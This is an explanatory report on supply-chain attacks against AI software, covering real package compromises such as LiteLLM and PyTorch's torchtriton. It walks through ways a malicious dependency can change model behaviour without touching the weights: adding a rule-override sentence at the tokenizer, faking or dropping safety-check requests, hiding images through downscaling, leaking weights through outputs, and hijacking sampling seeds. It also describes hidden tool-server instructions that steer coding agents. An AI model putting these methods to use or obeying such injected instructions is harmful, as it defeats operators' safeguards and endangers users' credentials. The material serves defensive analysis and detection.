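# Compromised libraries in AI software: how they alter model behaviour and how dependency analysis and runtime monitoring can detect it

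## What is an AI system's software made of, and who is trusted with it?

An AI system such as a chatbot consists of a trained model and the software that runs it. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers keep in a file separate from the code. The software that loads this file, feeds text into the model and turns the result back into text consists mostly of packages that outsiders wrote and published for anyone to use. A package that another program needs in order to run is called a dependency. Dependencies reach their users through authors, websites and build machines, which together make up the software supply chain. A supply-chain attack tampers with one part of this chain to reach the people who rely on it. Attackers have long used such attacks to steal passwords and take over computers. In an AI system, they can also use them to change the model's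 answers without changing the weights file.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how to return a pair of shoes. The application, which is the shop's own code, adds the shop's standing instructions and the earlier conversation to the question. It passes this text to a gateway library such as LiteLLM, which offers one interface to many models and sends each request to the right one. If the shop rents its model from a provider, the request goes over the network to the provider's machines, which run the remaining layers. If the shop runs an open model itself, it is responsible for those layers too.

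A model takes numbers as input, so the tokenizer cuts text into short pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with a whole number. Whoever controls the tokenizer therefore controls what the model receives. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a tokenizer can change how dangerous strings break into tokens.

The numbers then go to the framework, usually PyTorch, which supplies the mathematical operations. Transformers, a library from the company Hugging Face, runs on top of the framework and defines the model's architecture, meaning which operations happen in which order. For example, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a project that tests how models cope with varied inputs, uses PyTorch for computation and Transformers for loading and running models. It also uses vLLM, which serves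 many requests at once by letting new ones join a batch already in progress, and two web packages, FastAPI and Uvicorn, which run the router that chooses among models.

A deep-learning compiler often sits between the framework and the hardware and rewrites the model into faster code for a particular chip. PyTorch has had one built in since version 2.0. Alternatively, a separate runtime such as ONNX Runtime executes the model. Both kinds of software rearrange the computation. PyTorch and ONNX Runtime also accept third-party extensions that optimise the model's sequence of operations, add new operations or connect new hardware, and the attack in *(A)iSpy* (2026) exploits this extension mechanism.

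At the lowest level, GPU libraries such as Nvidia's CUDA use the weights to carry out the arithmetic on the graphics processor. This produces a score for every token the model could produce next. Sampling code picks one, typically using a random number generator, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Image models also use random numbers, and the attack in *DiffusionHijack* (2026) works on them through the random number generator alone, leaving the published weights unchanged.

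Checking the weights file covers only one layer of this path. Any of the other layers can alter the answer, and most of them are installed as packages.

### Packages and the people behind them

Python developers publish packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. Early in 2026 PyPI reported over 700,000 projects and more than a million users, and its blog later put the number of releases at roughly 9.9 million. No reviewer approves a release before it goes public. PyPI runs some automatic checks, such as for project names that imitate well-known ones, but otherwise it acts mainly on reports. In 2025 it processed more than 2,000 malware reports, handling 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). One full-time safety engineer does this work with a handful of volunteers and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. These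 response times are good for such a small team, but they measure how fast PyPI handles a report, and a malicious release is already available before anyone files one. PyPI Stats' *transformers* page shows about 4.5 million downloads of Transformers in a single day.

The usual Python installer, pip, fetches a package either as a source distribution, which is an archive of source code, or as a wheel, which is a built package holding exactly the files to be copied onto the user's machine. Much of the software that models run on has parts written in C, C++ or Rust. For such packages, the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* page explains, the wheel contains machine code and leaves out the source. A user therefore cannot simply open the wheel and read what it does. Each wheel also lists its files with a hash of each, a short fingerprint computed from the file's content. The hashes reveal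 a damaged download, but they don't protect against an author who put bad code in the wheel, because they then match the bad code.

When pip installs a wheel, it also installs the dependencies that the wheel declares, as pypackaging-native's *The multiple purposes of PyPI* describes, and then whatever those dependencies need in turn. A package installed because another dependency needs it is called a transitive dependency, and the developer who typed the install command may never have heard of it.

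### When a package's code runs

Code in a package can first run during installation. When pip finds no suitable wheel, it builds one from the source distribution, and the build runs code that the package's author chose. pip's *Secure installs* page states that default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Users can prevent this by restricting pip to wheels. Most installations use wheels anyway, so the build step gives attackers less opportunity than it once did, but the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* cites a count by Christopher Ariza in which 454 of the 1,000 top PyPI packages still shipped the older kind of build script.

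Wheels do not prevent packages from running code later. Whenever Python starts, it reads certain configuration files in the directory where packages are installed, and these files can contain code. That code runs "regardless of whether a particular module is actually going to be used", according to Python's *site* documentation. A malicious release of LiteLLM used this mechanism in March 2026. Python 3.15, released in October 2026, begins to replace the executable lines in the old files (which end in .pth) with a new kind of file that may only name a function to call. Python 3.18 will ignore the old lines. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), the proposal behind the change, acknowledges that this only partly closes the route, because a malicious package can still name a malicious function. But an auditor can see from a list of files where startup code exists.

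A package's code most commonly runs at import, when a program asks for the package by name. Python then runs all the code at the top level of the package's files, and if those files import other packages, their code runs too. A new option in Python 3.15, described in the release notes, delays running this code until the program first uses the package.

The function call comes last. The package receives data and returns a result, perhaps thousands of times a second, while the model runs. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, show that a called function can reach beyond the data it is given and change variables in the function that called it. Python does not isolate packages within a process, so a package that draws progress bars has the same access to the model as PyTorch.

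### How many packages, and how to count them

Gao and colleagues divide the machine-learning supply chain into five levels:

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ML ecosystem | The places and tools in which the community develops software | GitHub, Python, PyPI |
| ML projects | Finished applications and services | Chatbots, image generators |
| ML packages | Libraries that implement the basic functions of models | PyTorch, TensorFlow, Transformers |
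| Dependencies | Python packages that the projects and ML packages need | NumPy, tokenizers, requests, tqdm |
| ML runtime | The environment underneath | Python, CUDA |

Their "runtime" covers more than the word usually does in machine learning, where it means software such as ONNX Runtime that executes a model's computations. The scheme also has no level for the model's weights. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, in *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, add the weights by describing a second supply chain alongside the software one, in which training replaces the build and a model hub replaces the package index. Each point where an attacker can enter the software chain has a counterpart in the model chain. The two chains also meet, because a model repository can include code that runs when a user loads the model. Gao and colleagues found that developers often hard-code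 the setting that permits this.

Gao and colleagues found that Transformers had 305 direct and transitive dependencies, while requests, a basic package for web connections, had 14, even counting the packages its developers need to work on it. They also counted dependencies for PyPI packages from the 50 most popular machine-learning projects and the 50 most popular Linux projects on GitHub. No package in the Linux group had more than 150.

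The figure of 305 packages should be treated with caution because the paper does not list them or name a counting tool. A plain installation brings in far fewer. PyPI Stats lists nine required dependencies for version 5.4.0 of Transformers and 72 optional ones, including testing tools, Japanese dictionaries and PyTorch itself. The count of 305 very probably includes such optional and development packages. If so, it describes what the developers of Transformers rely on. A company that serves one model relies on a smaller set, which still includes PyTorch and its dependencies.

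*PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 packages across PyPI and found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 transitive ones. The transitive average counts a package once for every path that leads to it, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 305. The dependency trees contained nearly 48 million entries but only 57,767 different packages, because a great many projects depend on the same few. The deepest chain had 23 levels.

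Maintainers do not always see a reason to remove dependencies. Gao and colleagues describe two proposals to drop non-critical dependencies from PyTorch to reduce supply-chain risk. The maintainers rejected both, and one replied that the package in question was not large and that many users needed it anyway. A package's size matters for disk space but hardly matters for security, because a small package runs with the same rights as a large one.

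### Vulnerable packages and malicious packages

A vulnerable package contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, such as a function that handles a malicious file unsafely. The package's developers want the mistake fixed, and public databases record it so that users can upgrade. A malicious package, or a malicious release of a good package, is designed to do harm, and installing or importing it may be enough to cause that harm.

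Most of the recorded problems in AI software are accidental vulnerabilities rather than sabotage. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the import statements in open language-model repositories, identified 388 outside packages, and collected 890 vulnerabilities in that supply chain from the records of Snyk, a security company. The total reflects maintenance much more than sabotage, because a new malicious release isn't in any database until somebody discovers it. A project with no known vulnerabilities may therefore still be running a malicious release.

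### Harm to the host and harm to the model's behaviour

Malicious code in an AI system can harm the host (the machine and the accounts it can reach) by stealing keys, copying files or giving an outsider remote control. To do this, the code must ask the operating system to open files or network connections. Each such request is a system call, which a monitor can watch for. *DySec* (2025), a detector for malicious Python packages, records 36 features while a package installs, including system calls, network traffic and directory access. It flagged 11 packages that PyPI had classed as harmless, and PyPI's maintainers removed four of them.

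Code that harms the model's behaviour can work without making these requests. The package's code runs in the same process as the model, and that process's memory already holds the input, the weights and the functions that process them. The code can change a number or replace a function there without opening a file or a connection. The system then returns the altered answer as it would any other. Gao and colleagues assume a defender who watches for both suspicious system calls and unexpected traffic, and they design their attacks to produce neither. They also show how a compromised package could steal a model's weights this way, by hiding them in the model's ordinary outputs.

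The code for a behavioural attack still has to arrive in some release, and someone who reads it for its effect on the model may recognise it. But a monitor designed to catch stolen keys will not detect an attack that only changes the model's behaviour.

Altered behaviour is easiest to hide when it is rare. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a compromised package wraps the function that runs an image classifier and checks a few pixels in each picture. If those pixels hold certain secret values, the wrapper returns the category the attacker wants; otherwise it returns the model's real answer. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike the older kind of backdoor, which the model learns from poisoned training data and which leaves a trace in the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning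 in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which the attacker packages an untouched model with a modified wrapper and re-uploads it to a public platform as if it were the official release.

Ordinary testing will almost never set off such a trigger. If five pixel values must each match a specific number out of 256, a picture with random pixels will set it off about once in 1.1 trillion tries. On every other picture, the classifier scores exactly as well as before.

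## How have AI libraries been compromised so far?

Since 2022, attackers have put malicious code into several widely used AI packages, usually by gaining the ability to publish new releases. Most of this code stole passwords and access keys. None of the known releases directly changed a model's answers. Some attackers have changed what AI agents do by giving them instructions or tools. ByteDance has also accused a former intern of sabotaging model training from inside the company.

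| Package | Date | Way in | Time on PyPI | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, a dependency of PyTorch's nightly builds | December 2022 | A public package with the same name as a private one | About five days | Theft of keys and files |
| Ultralytics | December 2024 | A flaw in the automated build | About 12 hours for the first release | Cryptocurrency mining |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | March 2026 | A publishing token exposed through the Trivy scanner | 2 hours 32 minutes | Theft of credentials |
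| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | October 2026 | A leaked key that led to the GitHub owner's account | 1 hour 43 minutes | Theft of credentials, plus hourly downloads of new code |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | November 2026 | Unconfirmed | At most 55 and 22 minutes | Theft of credentials |

### PyTorch in 2022 and Ultralytics in 2024

In December 2022, an attacker compromised PyTorch's nightly builds, the experimental versions it publishes every day, without needing a stolen password. The builds depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. This technique is called dependency confusion. Anyone who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip from 25 to 30 December received the malicious package, but stable releases were not affected. When a program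 imported the package, it collected SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and other files from the user's home directory. It sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the lookups that turn web addresses into numerical ones. PyTorch renamed the real dependency and registered a harmless placeholder under the old name.

Ultralytics makes the YOLO models, which find objects in images. In December 2024 an attacker proposed a change to its GitHub project from a branch whose name contained commands. The automated build ran those commands, which let the attacker tamper with files that the build later reused. Ultralytics' official process then published a release containing a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn money. A user noticed that the package on PyPI differed from the source code on GitHub. The maintainers published a replacement, but it came from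 the same build and also contained the miner. Two days later the attacker uploaded two more releases with a PyPI token that still worked.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

The maintainers of the gateway library LiteLLM lost control of its releases twice in 2026. In the first attack, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, a scanner that finds known flaws in software, and LiteLLM's automated build downloaded it. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build script installed the newest Trivy on every run without checking its version or hash. The malicious scanner exposed LiteLLM's token for publishing to PyPI, and on 24 March the attackers uploaded two releases without going through LiteLLM's release process.

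The two releases differed in when their malicious code ran. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 carried the code in the file that runs the gateway server. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a .pth startup file, so the malware ran in every Python process in that installation. The malware collected SSH keys, database passwords, cloud credentials and any secrets in environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit from the system. It then encrypted the data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

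According to Trend Micro, the attack was discovered because a bug in the startup file crashed machines. The file launched a new Python process to steal data, but that process also read the startup file and launched another, and so on until the machine crashed. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, describes how the developer Callum McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to confirm the malware and decide what to do. Claude examined a fresh download in an isolated container, found the file and suggested reporting it to PyPI's security address.

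According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Thirteen users reported the package, and PyPI quarantined it 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM says the releases were live for about 40 minutes, which would mean PyPI quarantined them before receiving the first report. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine and holds the records.

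In that time, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. The number of people affected is unknown, because automated builds often download the same package repeatedly. PyPI estimated from the package's usual traffic that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version available. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle of the gateway and everything it needs, was not affected because its developers had pinned the dependencies.

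### LiteLLM again, in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes, including separate repositories for testing and releasing, signed Docker images, and PyPI's Trusted Publishing system. Trusted Publishing gives an approved build a short-lived credential, so the project no longer stores a long-lived token that someone could steal. This closed the route the attackers had used in March, but in October an attacker took over the release process itself.

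*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key was added to a public LiteLLM repository. The key gave access to an internal platform that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. The developers quickly noticed, removed the file from the repository's visible history and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

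The attacker used it on 10 October, four and a half months later. The agent platform needed a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes, and LiteLLM had given it one belonging to the GitHub organisation's owner, with the owner's full permissions. The attacker extracted that token and gained access to every LiteLLM repository, then ran code in LiteLLM's automated builds and obtained two engineers' tokens.

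On 21 October the attacker first submitted an ordinary proposal to make the release process fetch its source from a malicious repository, but it failed for lack of approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the approval rules. The malicious repository belonged to "Berri-AI", with a hyphen, while the genuine one belongs to "BerriAI", according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

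Days earlier, LiteLLM had also relaxed a second safeguard, a rule that releases needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. It wanted to publish fixes more often, so it let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker held two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's powers could have removed the rule anyway, though that would have left more conspicuous log entries.

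The rest of the day went as follows, in UTC:

- **11:40:** Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI, and Docker images followed six minutes later.
- **11:53:** The attacker began deleting the records of the release run.
- **12:06:** Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack.
- **Shortly before 13:00:** LiteLLM learned of the malicious release.
- **13:23:** PyPI quarantined it.
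- **14:20:** LiteLLM finished removing the Docker images, after waking the people who had access to that registry.

LiteLLM's own process had built and signed the release, so a valid signature showed only that it came from there.

The payload was more capable than the one in March. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found two programs that started with every Python process. One stole credentials, including browser passwords and the keys for AI providers that a LiteLLM gateway keeps in its database. The other stayed in the background, and every hour it ran the theft again and then fetched and ran whatever code the attacker's server supplied. ("Backdoor" in the title means remote access of this kind and has nothing to do with triggers in a model's input.)

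None of this code appeared in LiteLLM's public source. Singh compared the release's source archive with the repository and found one unexplained line in the build settings. The archive also matched a later version of the code than its label indicated. Anyone can make this comparison without knowing what the malicious code does.

Users downloaded the release about 49,000 times, according to a count by the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker wanted access to AI models. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, they were testing which ones they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud logins. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, they had also looked mainly for keys to paid models.

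### Microsoft's Agent Framework and other recent cases

Microsoft's Agent Framework is a Python package for building AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. On 17 November 2026, malicious versions appeared on PyPI at 20:35 and 21:08 UTC, and both were gone by 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026). Each installed a startup file, as in the LiteLLM attacks, and searched mainly for credentials to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The second version used different file names, so a search for the first version's files would have missed it. It also requested temporary identity tokens from GitHub's build service, which in some configurations can be exchanged for access to Azure without a stored password.

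The attacker sent the stolen data to webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests. Using the free tier limited the damage, because free addresses stop recording after 100 requests. Wiz confirmed that this one had captured at most 50. No one has confirmed how the attacker gained the right to publish. The GitHub project contained no matching release, and the first malicious version lacked the source archive that normally accompanies a release, which suggests that the attacker uploaded it directly to PyPI.

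In May, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for using Mistral's models. Tom's Hardware reported that the code ran on import, downloaded a second program and launched it on Linux. The downloaded file was named after the Transformers library, presumably to look ordinary on a machine used for AI. The same campaign hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package index. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly without importing the package.

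The attackers in this campaign used stolen credentials to compromise more software. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, they stole credentials on 11 May through TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and used them a week later to publish a malicious extension for a code editor, which led to a breach of GitHub. PyPI had described the same cycle after March, in which malware finds publishing tokens on a developer's machine and the attackers use them to infect further packages. Attackers therefore have a reason to steal credentials even when they have no interest in the first victim.

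The latest case, reported on 3 December 2026, involves small general-purpose packages with no particular connection to AI, but its method matters for anyone testing AI dependencies. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) reports findings by the security company Island. The attackers encrypted the payload and derived the key from the name of a module that is present only when the program has already loaded the requests package. The payload therefore runs in a real project that has already imported requests, but not when a scanner imports the malicious package on its own. In the latest wave, the attackers also split the malicious code between two packages from different accounts so that neither looked dangerous alone. The campaign had been running since 25 September, far longer than any of the attacks on popular packages.

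### Attacks that change what an agent does

An attacker who controls the text an agent reads or the tools it uses can use the agent to do harm, and several attacks have worked this way. In July 2025, an outsider used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to insert instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and Amazon shipped them in an official release. The instructions were to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but Amazon said that an error in the inserted code prevented it from running. Earlier versions of postmark-mcp, an npm package that lets assistants send email, worked as advertised, but in September 2025 the security company Koi reported that the package had begun sending its author a copy of every message.

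In February 2026, Socket, another security company, described at least 19 malicious npm packages that targeted coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The malware stole credentials directly, and also added a rogue tool server to the assistant's settings to get the assistant to hand them over. A tool server is a program that gives an assistant extra abilities, with a written description of each. The rogue server's descriptions contained hidden instructions to read SSH keys and cloud credentials and pass them to the tool.

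In a related attack in June 2026, hackers planted credential-stealing malware in Microsoft's own repositories. It would run when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, according to researchers cited in 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*. Microsoft shut down more than 70 repositories while it investigated. StepSecurity found four configuration files that pointed to the same credential stealer. One worked in an ordinary code editor without AI. The attackers got in through the account of a contributor whose credentials they had already used against PyPI in May. They used the AI tools to start the malware, and nothing suggests that they wanted to influence the models' answers.

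These cases count as altered model behaviour because the assistant does something its intended code and settings would not produce. But they are easier to investigate than a change to the model's computation, because the rogue instructions are readable text and the rogue server is listed in a settings file.

In a break-in investigated by Microsoft (2026), attackers used a technique much closer to the hidden wrapper that Gao and colleagues built around an image classifier. The target was a deployment of RAGFlow, an application that lets models answer questions from a company's documents. The attackers changed the application's startup code to load a small hook, which wrapped the function that handles model settings. Whenever someone entered a key for an AI provider, the hook sent the attackers a copy and let the application continue normally. If the copying failed, the hook suppressed the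 error.

The attackers probably entered through RAGFlow's exposed web interface, not through a compromised package. Still, the attack shows that criminals already replace functions inside running AI applications. They could use the same method to change a model's answers by replacing the function that returns them.

### The alleged sabotage at ByteDance

The best-known accusation of tampering with a model's computation is against an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. According to online rumours, the interference had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language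 models. In November it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

In an open letter on GitHub, an anonymous writer accused the intern of altering the copy of PyTorch on the company's shared computers, including the parts that set random numbers, load training data and adjust the weights. The writer also described model files that ran hidden code when colleagues loaded them. ByteDance has not publicly confirmed these details. According to the company, the former intern told others that someone else was responsible. The saboteur's identity, the method and the extent of the loss remain in dispute, but the company maintains that somebody deliberately disrupted the training.

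If the letter is right, the saboteur changed a model by changing a library, which an outsider could also do with a compromised package. But an insider has the advantage of knowing which experiments the victims are running, reaching the shared machines without publishing anything, and being able to watch the search for the fault. The alleged damage was crude enough for the team to notice that training was failing. A backdoor that left ordinary results intact would have given them much less reason to investigate.

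### Why are there no known attacks on a model's answers through a library?

Profit explains much of why attackers have stolen credentials rather than changed models' answers. A stolen cloud login is useful within hours and in the same way for every victim. Changing a model's answers makes money only if the attacker knows what the model is for and can profit from a particular mistake. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker could run any code on the infected machines, many of them presumably gateways through which every question and answer passed, but the first known use of what was stolen was to look for access to AI models. Microsoft saw similar priorities in the RAGFlow case and two other break-ins at AI systems, where the attackers wanted credentials or computing power for mining.

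The October malware fetched new code every hour, so analysts cannot tell from the malicious release's files what the attacker's server later sent to each machine. A change to one victim's model would probably have come in one of these later downloads.

The other explanation is that outsiders may have carried out attacks on models' answers that were never detected. Suppose there have been five such attacks, each with a 10% chance of becoming known. The chance that all five would remain unknown is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each attack had a 90% chance of becoming known, that figure would be 0.001%. The lack of known attacks could therefore be very weak or very strong evidence that few or none have happened, depending on the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

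That rate surely differs between kinds of attack. A malicious release of a popular package attracts attention whatever its payload. The Ultralytics user and Singh both found differences between the published package and its public source, and those differences would also have been there if the code had tampered with answers. Widespread attacks that tamper with answers are therefore probably rare. A targeted attack could use a little-known package or a single company's internal copy of a library, which few outsiders would examine. It also wouldn't cause the kind of crashes that exposed the March malware, unless the attacker made a similar mistake.

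For six days in July 2026, two versions of the LiteLLM gateway accidentally moved certain instructions to a different part of the requests that some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, were sending to the model through Amazon's cloud. According to LiteLLM, the answers remained correct, but the provider could no longer reuse much of its earlier work on the same text. The share of requests that benefited from this reuse fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending by the teams that reported the problem doubled or tripled. Users had no other symptoms to notice, and a malicious change to the same messages would not have raised their bills if it had left this reuse intact.

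## How can a Python package change a model's behaviour without touching its weights?

A package can change a model's behaviour by interfering with the software that prepares the model's input, does the arithmetic or turns the result into an answer. Researchers have used the memory that Python packages share to insert instructions into a prompt, disable a safety check and control which picture an image generator produces.

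### Shared memory

Python keeps one copy of each package a program imports, and every file that imports the package gets that same copy. Any package can reassign the names in that copy, including the names of functions. Gao and colleagues see this as the root cause of the attacks they describe. In their example, a dependency imports PyTorch and sets torch.pi, PyTorch's value for pi, to 3.0. When the application then imports PyTorch in the ordinary way and reads torch.pi, it gets 3.0. If PyTorch isn't installed, the dependency continues without an error.

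PyTorch's files on disk stay as its developers published them, so a hash check finds nothing wrong. The same kind of assignment can replace a function. The replacement usually calls the original, so the program still works, but changes the original's input or output. Programmers call this monkey-patching and also use it for legitimate purposes such as testing.

A Python package can change a model's behaviour just by being imported. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026), a study of mistakes in legitimate packages, points out that an import can change security settings before the application calls any of the package's functions. Such mistakes are usually easy to notice, as 97.6% of the bugs the study found in projects' histories that took effect during import stopped or disrupted the program. A replaced function that still returns plausible results does not cause this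 disruption.

Python keeps a record of every call in progress, which contains the function's variables and a link to the function that called it. A called function can use this link to reach its caller's variables. In another of Gao and colleagues' examples, a function that receives no data adds a word to one of its caller's lists. An attacker could write either technique in C and publish only the machine code, which would look normal in an AI package.

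The attackers in the RAGFlow case replaced a function after breaking in. Others have replaced functions through a transitive dependency, though not to attack a model. Boychenko (2025), in *Monkey-Patched PyPI Packages Use Transitive Dependencies to Steal Solana Private Keys*, describes a package named semantic-types that replaced the functions that create keys for Solana cryptocurrency wallets. Five other packages by the same attacker depended on it. The new functions still returned a valid key but also sent the attacker a copy in the background. The first versions were harmless, and the attacker added the malicious code about a month later. Users downloaded the six packages more than 25,900 times.

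### Ways to interfere with a model

The trigger in Gao and colleagues' image classifier can be only a few pixels because a replaced function can compare numbers exactly. A backdoor trained into the weights typically needs a visible pattern or distinctive noise as its trigger, because the model has to learn to recognise it.

For language models, a compromised package can replace the tokenizer's main function with one that adds a sentence to the text before converting it to tokens. The sentence tells the model that it may ignore its rules if the user mentions a certain secret word. Many applications check incoming messages for such instructions, but they do so before the message reaches the tokenizer, so they miss the added sentence.

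A compromised dependency can also change how software shrinks a photograph to the size a model takes as input. A safe method averages all the pixels in each small area. Nearest-neighbour scaling, which takes less computation, keeps one pixel from each area and discards the rest. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side then keeps one pixel in 16, and someone who knows which ones survive can hide a second picture in them. People see the full-size photograph while the model receives the hidden one. The compromised dependency makes the name of the safe method refer to the unsafe one. The service's code still calls the safe method by name, so a reviewer who reads that code will find no mistake. The attacker can then submit prepared pictures like any other customer.

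A compromised package can also disable a safety check. Some applications send each prompt to a separate service that checks for attempts to get around the model's rules. The package can replace the function that sends web requests, then drop the request or substitute a harmless prompt. Dropping the request would fail if the application refuses prompts it cannot check, but substitution would still work because the checking service approves the harmless prompt. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the package acts before the program encrypts the text. In a similar example, the package defeats a defence against model theft that rejects queries when a classifier's confidence is suspiciously low. It inflates the confidence scores without changing the predicted category.

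A replaced function can leak the weights through an image generator's outputs by writing them into the last bit of each colour value, which changes the colour too little for anyone to see. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, so it can carry 24 kilobytes. At that rate, stealing a model with a billion weights of two bytes each would take about 81,000 images. Limiting requests per customer would slow the theft, and saving the images as JPEGs would normally destroy the hidden data. Stealing a language model's weights is simpler because the function can return them as text.

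Gao and colleagues present short proof-of-concept code and do not measure how often the attacks succeed against deployed services. Anyone can confirm that the mechanism works by reproducing the torch.pi example, which takes a minute. In a real attack, the package would also have to find the right functions in the victim's software, and the sentence added at the tokenizer has an effect only if the model follows it.

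### Choosing the noise behind an image

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from a grid of random numbers, called noise, and turn it into a picture in a series of steps. At each step the model estimates what is noise, guided by the prompt, and the software removes some of it. With a deterministic sampler, the software draws no more random numbers after the start, so each step follows entirely from the one before. The finished image is then a fixed function of the starting noise and the prompt:

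image = f(noise, prompt)

The weights and settings determine f. If neither changes, a user who repeats a prompt gets a new picture only because the software draws new noise.

The attack in *DiffusionHijack* removes that variation. A malicious package replaces the function that draws the noise with one that always returns the same stored grid, which the attacker chose because it produces a particular image from a particular prompt. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step. For these, the package also fixes the generator's seed, the number from which it computes all the others, so the later noise repeats too.

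The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL, with ten prompts and ten runs of each, or 100 trials per condition. They compared images with a similarity score that equals 1 when two images are identical. The results for version 1.5 were as follows:

| Condition | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Attack, prompt known in advance | 1.00 |
| No attack, ordinary random numbers | 0.18 |
| Attack, prompt unknown | 0.22 to 0.28 |
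| Quantum random numbers, in the unknown-prompt test | 0.07 to 0.11 |

When the attacker knew the prompt, all three models reproduced the chosen image exactly in every trial. This result follows from the formula, so repeated successes add little evidence beyond the first. The attacker's control is still limited, because the unaltered model must be able to produce the chosen image from that prompt.

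The effect was much weaker when the attacker did not know the prompt. Similarity was 0.22 at the guidance setting used in the main experiments, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. That is barely above the 0.18 for ordinary images in the main experiment, although the two experiments evidently paired images differently, since quantum noise scored 0.18 in one and 0.11 in the other at the same setting. These figures do not support the abstract's claim that the attack works "independently of the user's prompt". The stored noise probably influences the layout, while the prompt still determines what the picture shows.

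The researchers also report that 98% to 100% of images with deliberately unsuitable content passed Stable Diffusion's safety checker. An attacker can run the same checker in advance and keep only noise that produces images that pass, so the checker is mostly at fault.

### Is the attack undetectable?

*DiffusionHijack* calls the attack "inherently undetectable" by existing model audits and content filters, which is largely fair for an audit of the weights or a filter that looks at one prompt or image at a time. But a user can detect it by running the same prompt twice with different seeds. The images should differ, but under this attack they are identical. In the paper's illustration, the attacked software produced pixel-identical images in three runs of a prompt for a cat on a windowsill. Each image took three to five seconds on the researchers' hardware, so the test takes about ten seconds.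 Calling the random function twice and comparing the numbers would be faster.

A more careful attacker could pass this test. A package can read its caller's variables, so it could check the prompt and supply the stored noise only when it matches a target prompt. Every other prompt would give varied images, so a tester would have to guess the target prompt.

Tampered noise doesn't have to repeat. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) had already shown this for a different use of random numbers, randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an input many times to certify how far the input can change before the model's decision does. Replacing the noise with a visibly different distribution was fairly easy to detect. But altering one bit in every 64 from the generator misstated the certified robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the generator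 still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. Testing whether random numbers repeat or look random therefore rules out only the cruder attacks.

*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The sampling code lays the probabilities of all possible next tokens end to end between 0 and 1, then draws a random number to pick one. If "yes" covers the range from 0 to 0.6 and "no" the range from 0.6 to 0.9, a compromised package can force "no" by returning 0.7. The attack produced exactly the intended tokens in 538 of 540 trials on GPT-2, a small, old model, and in every trial on four larger models. Safety training gave no protection, because it changes the probabilities and the attack acts after the model has computed them.

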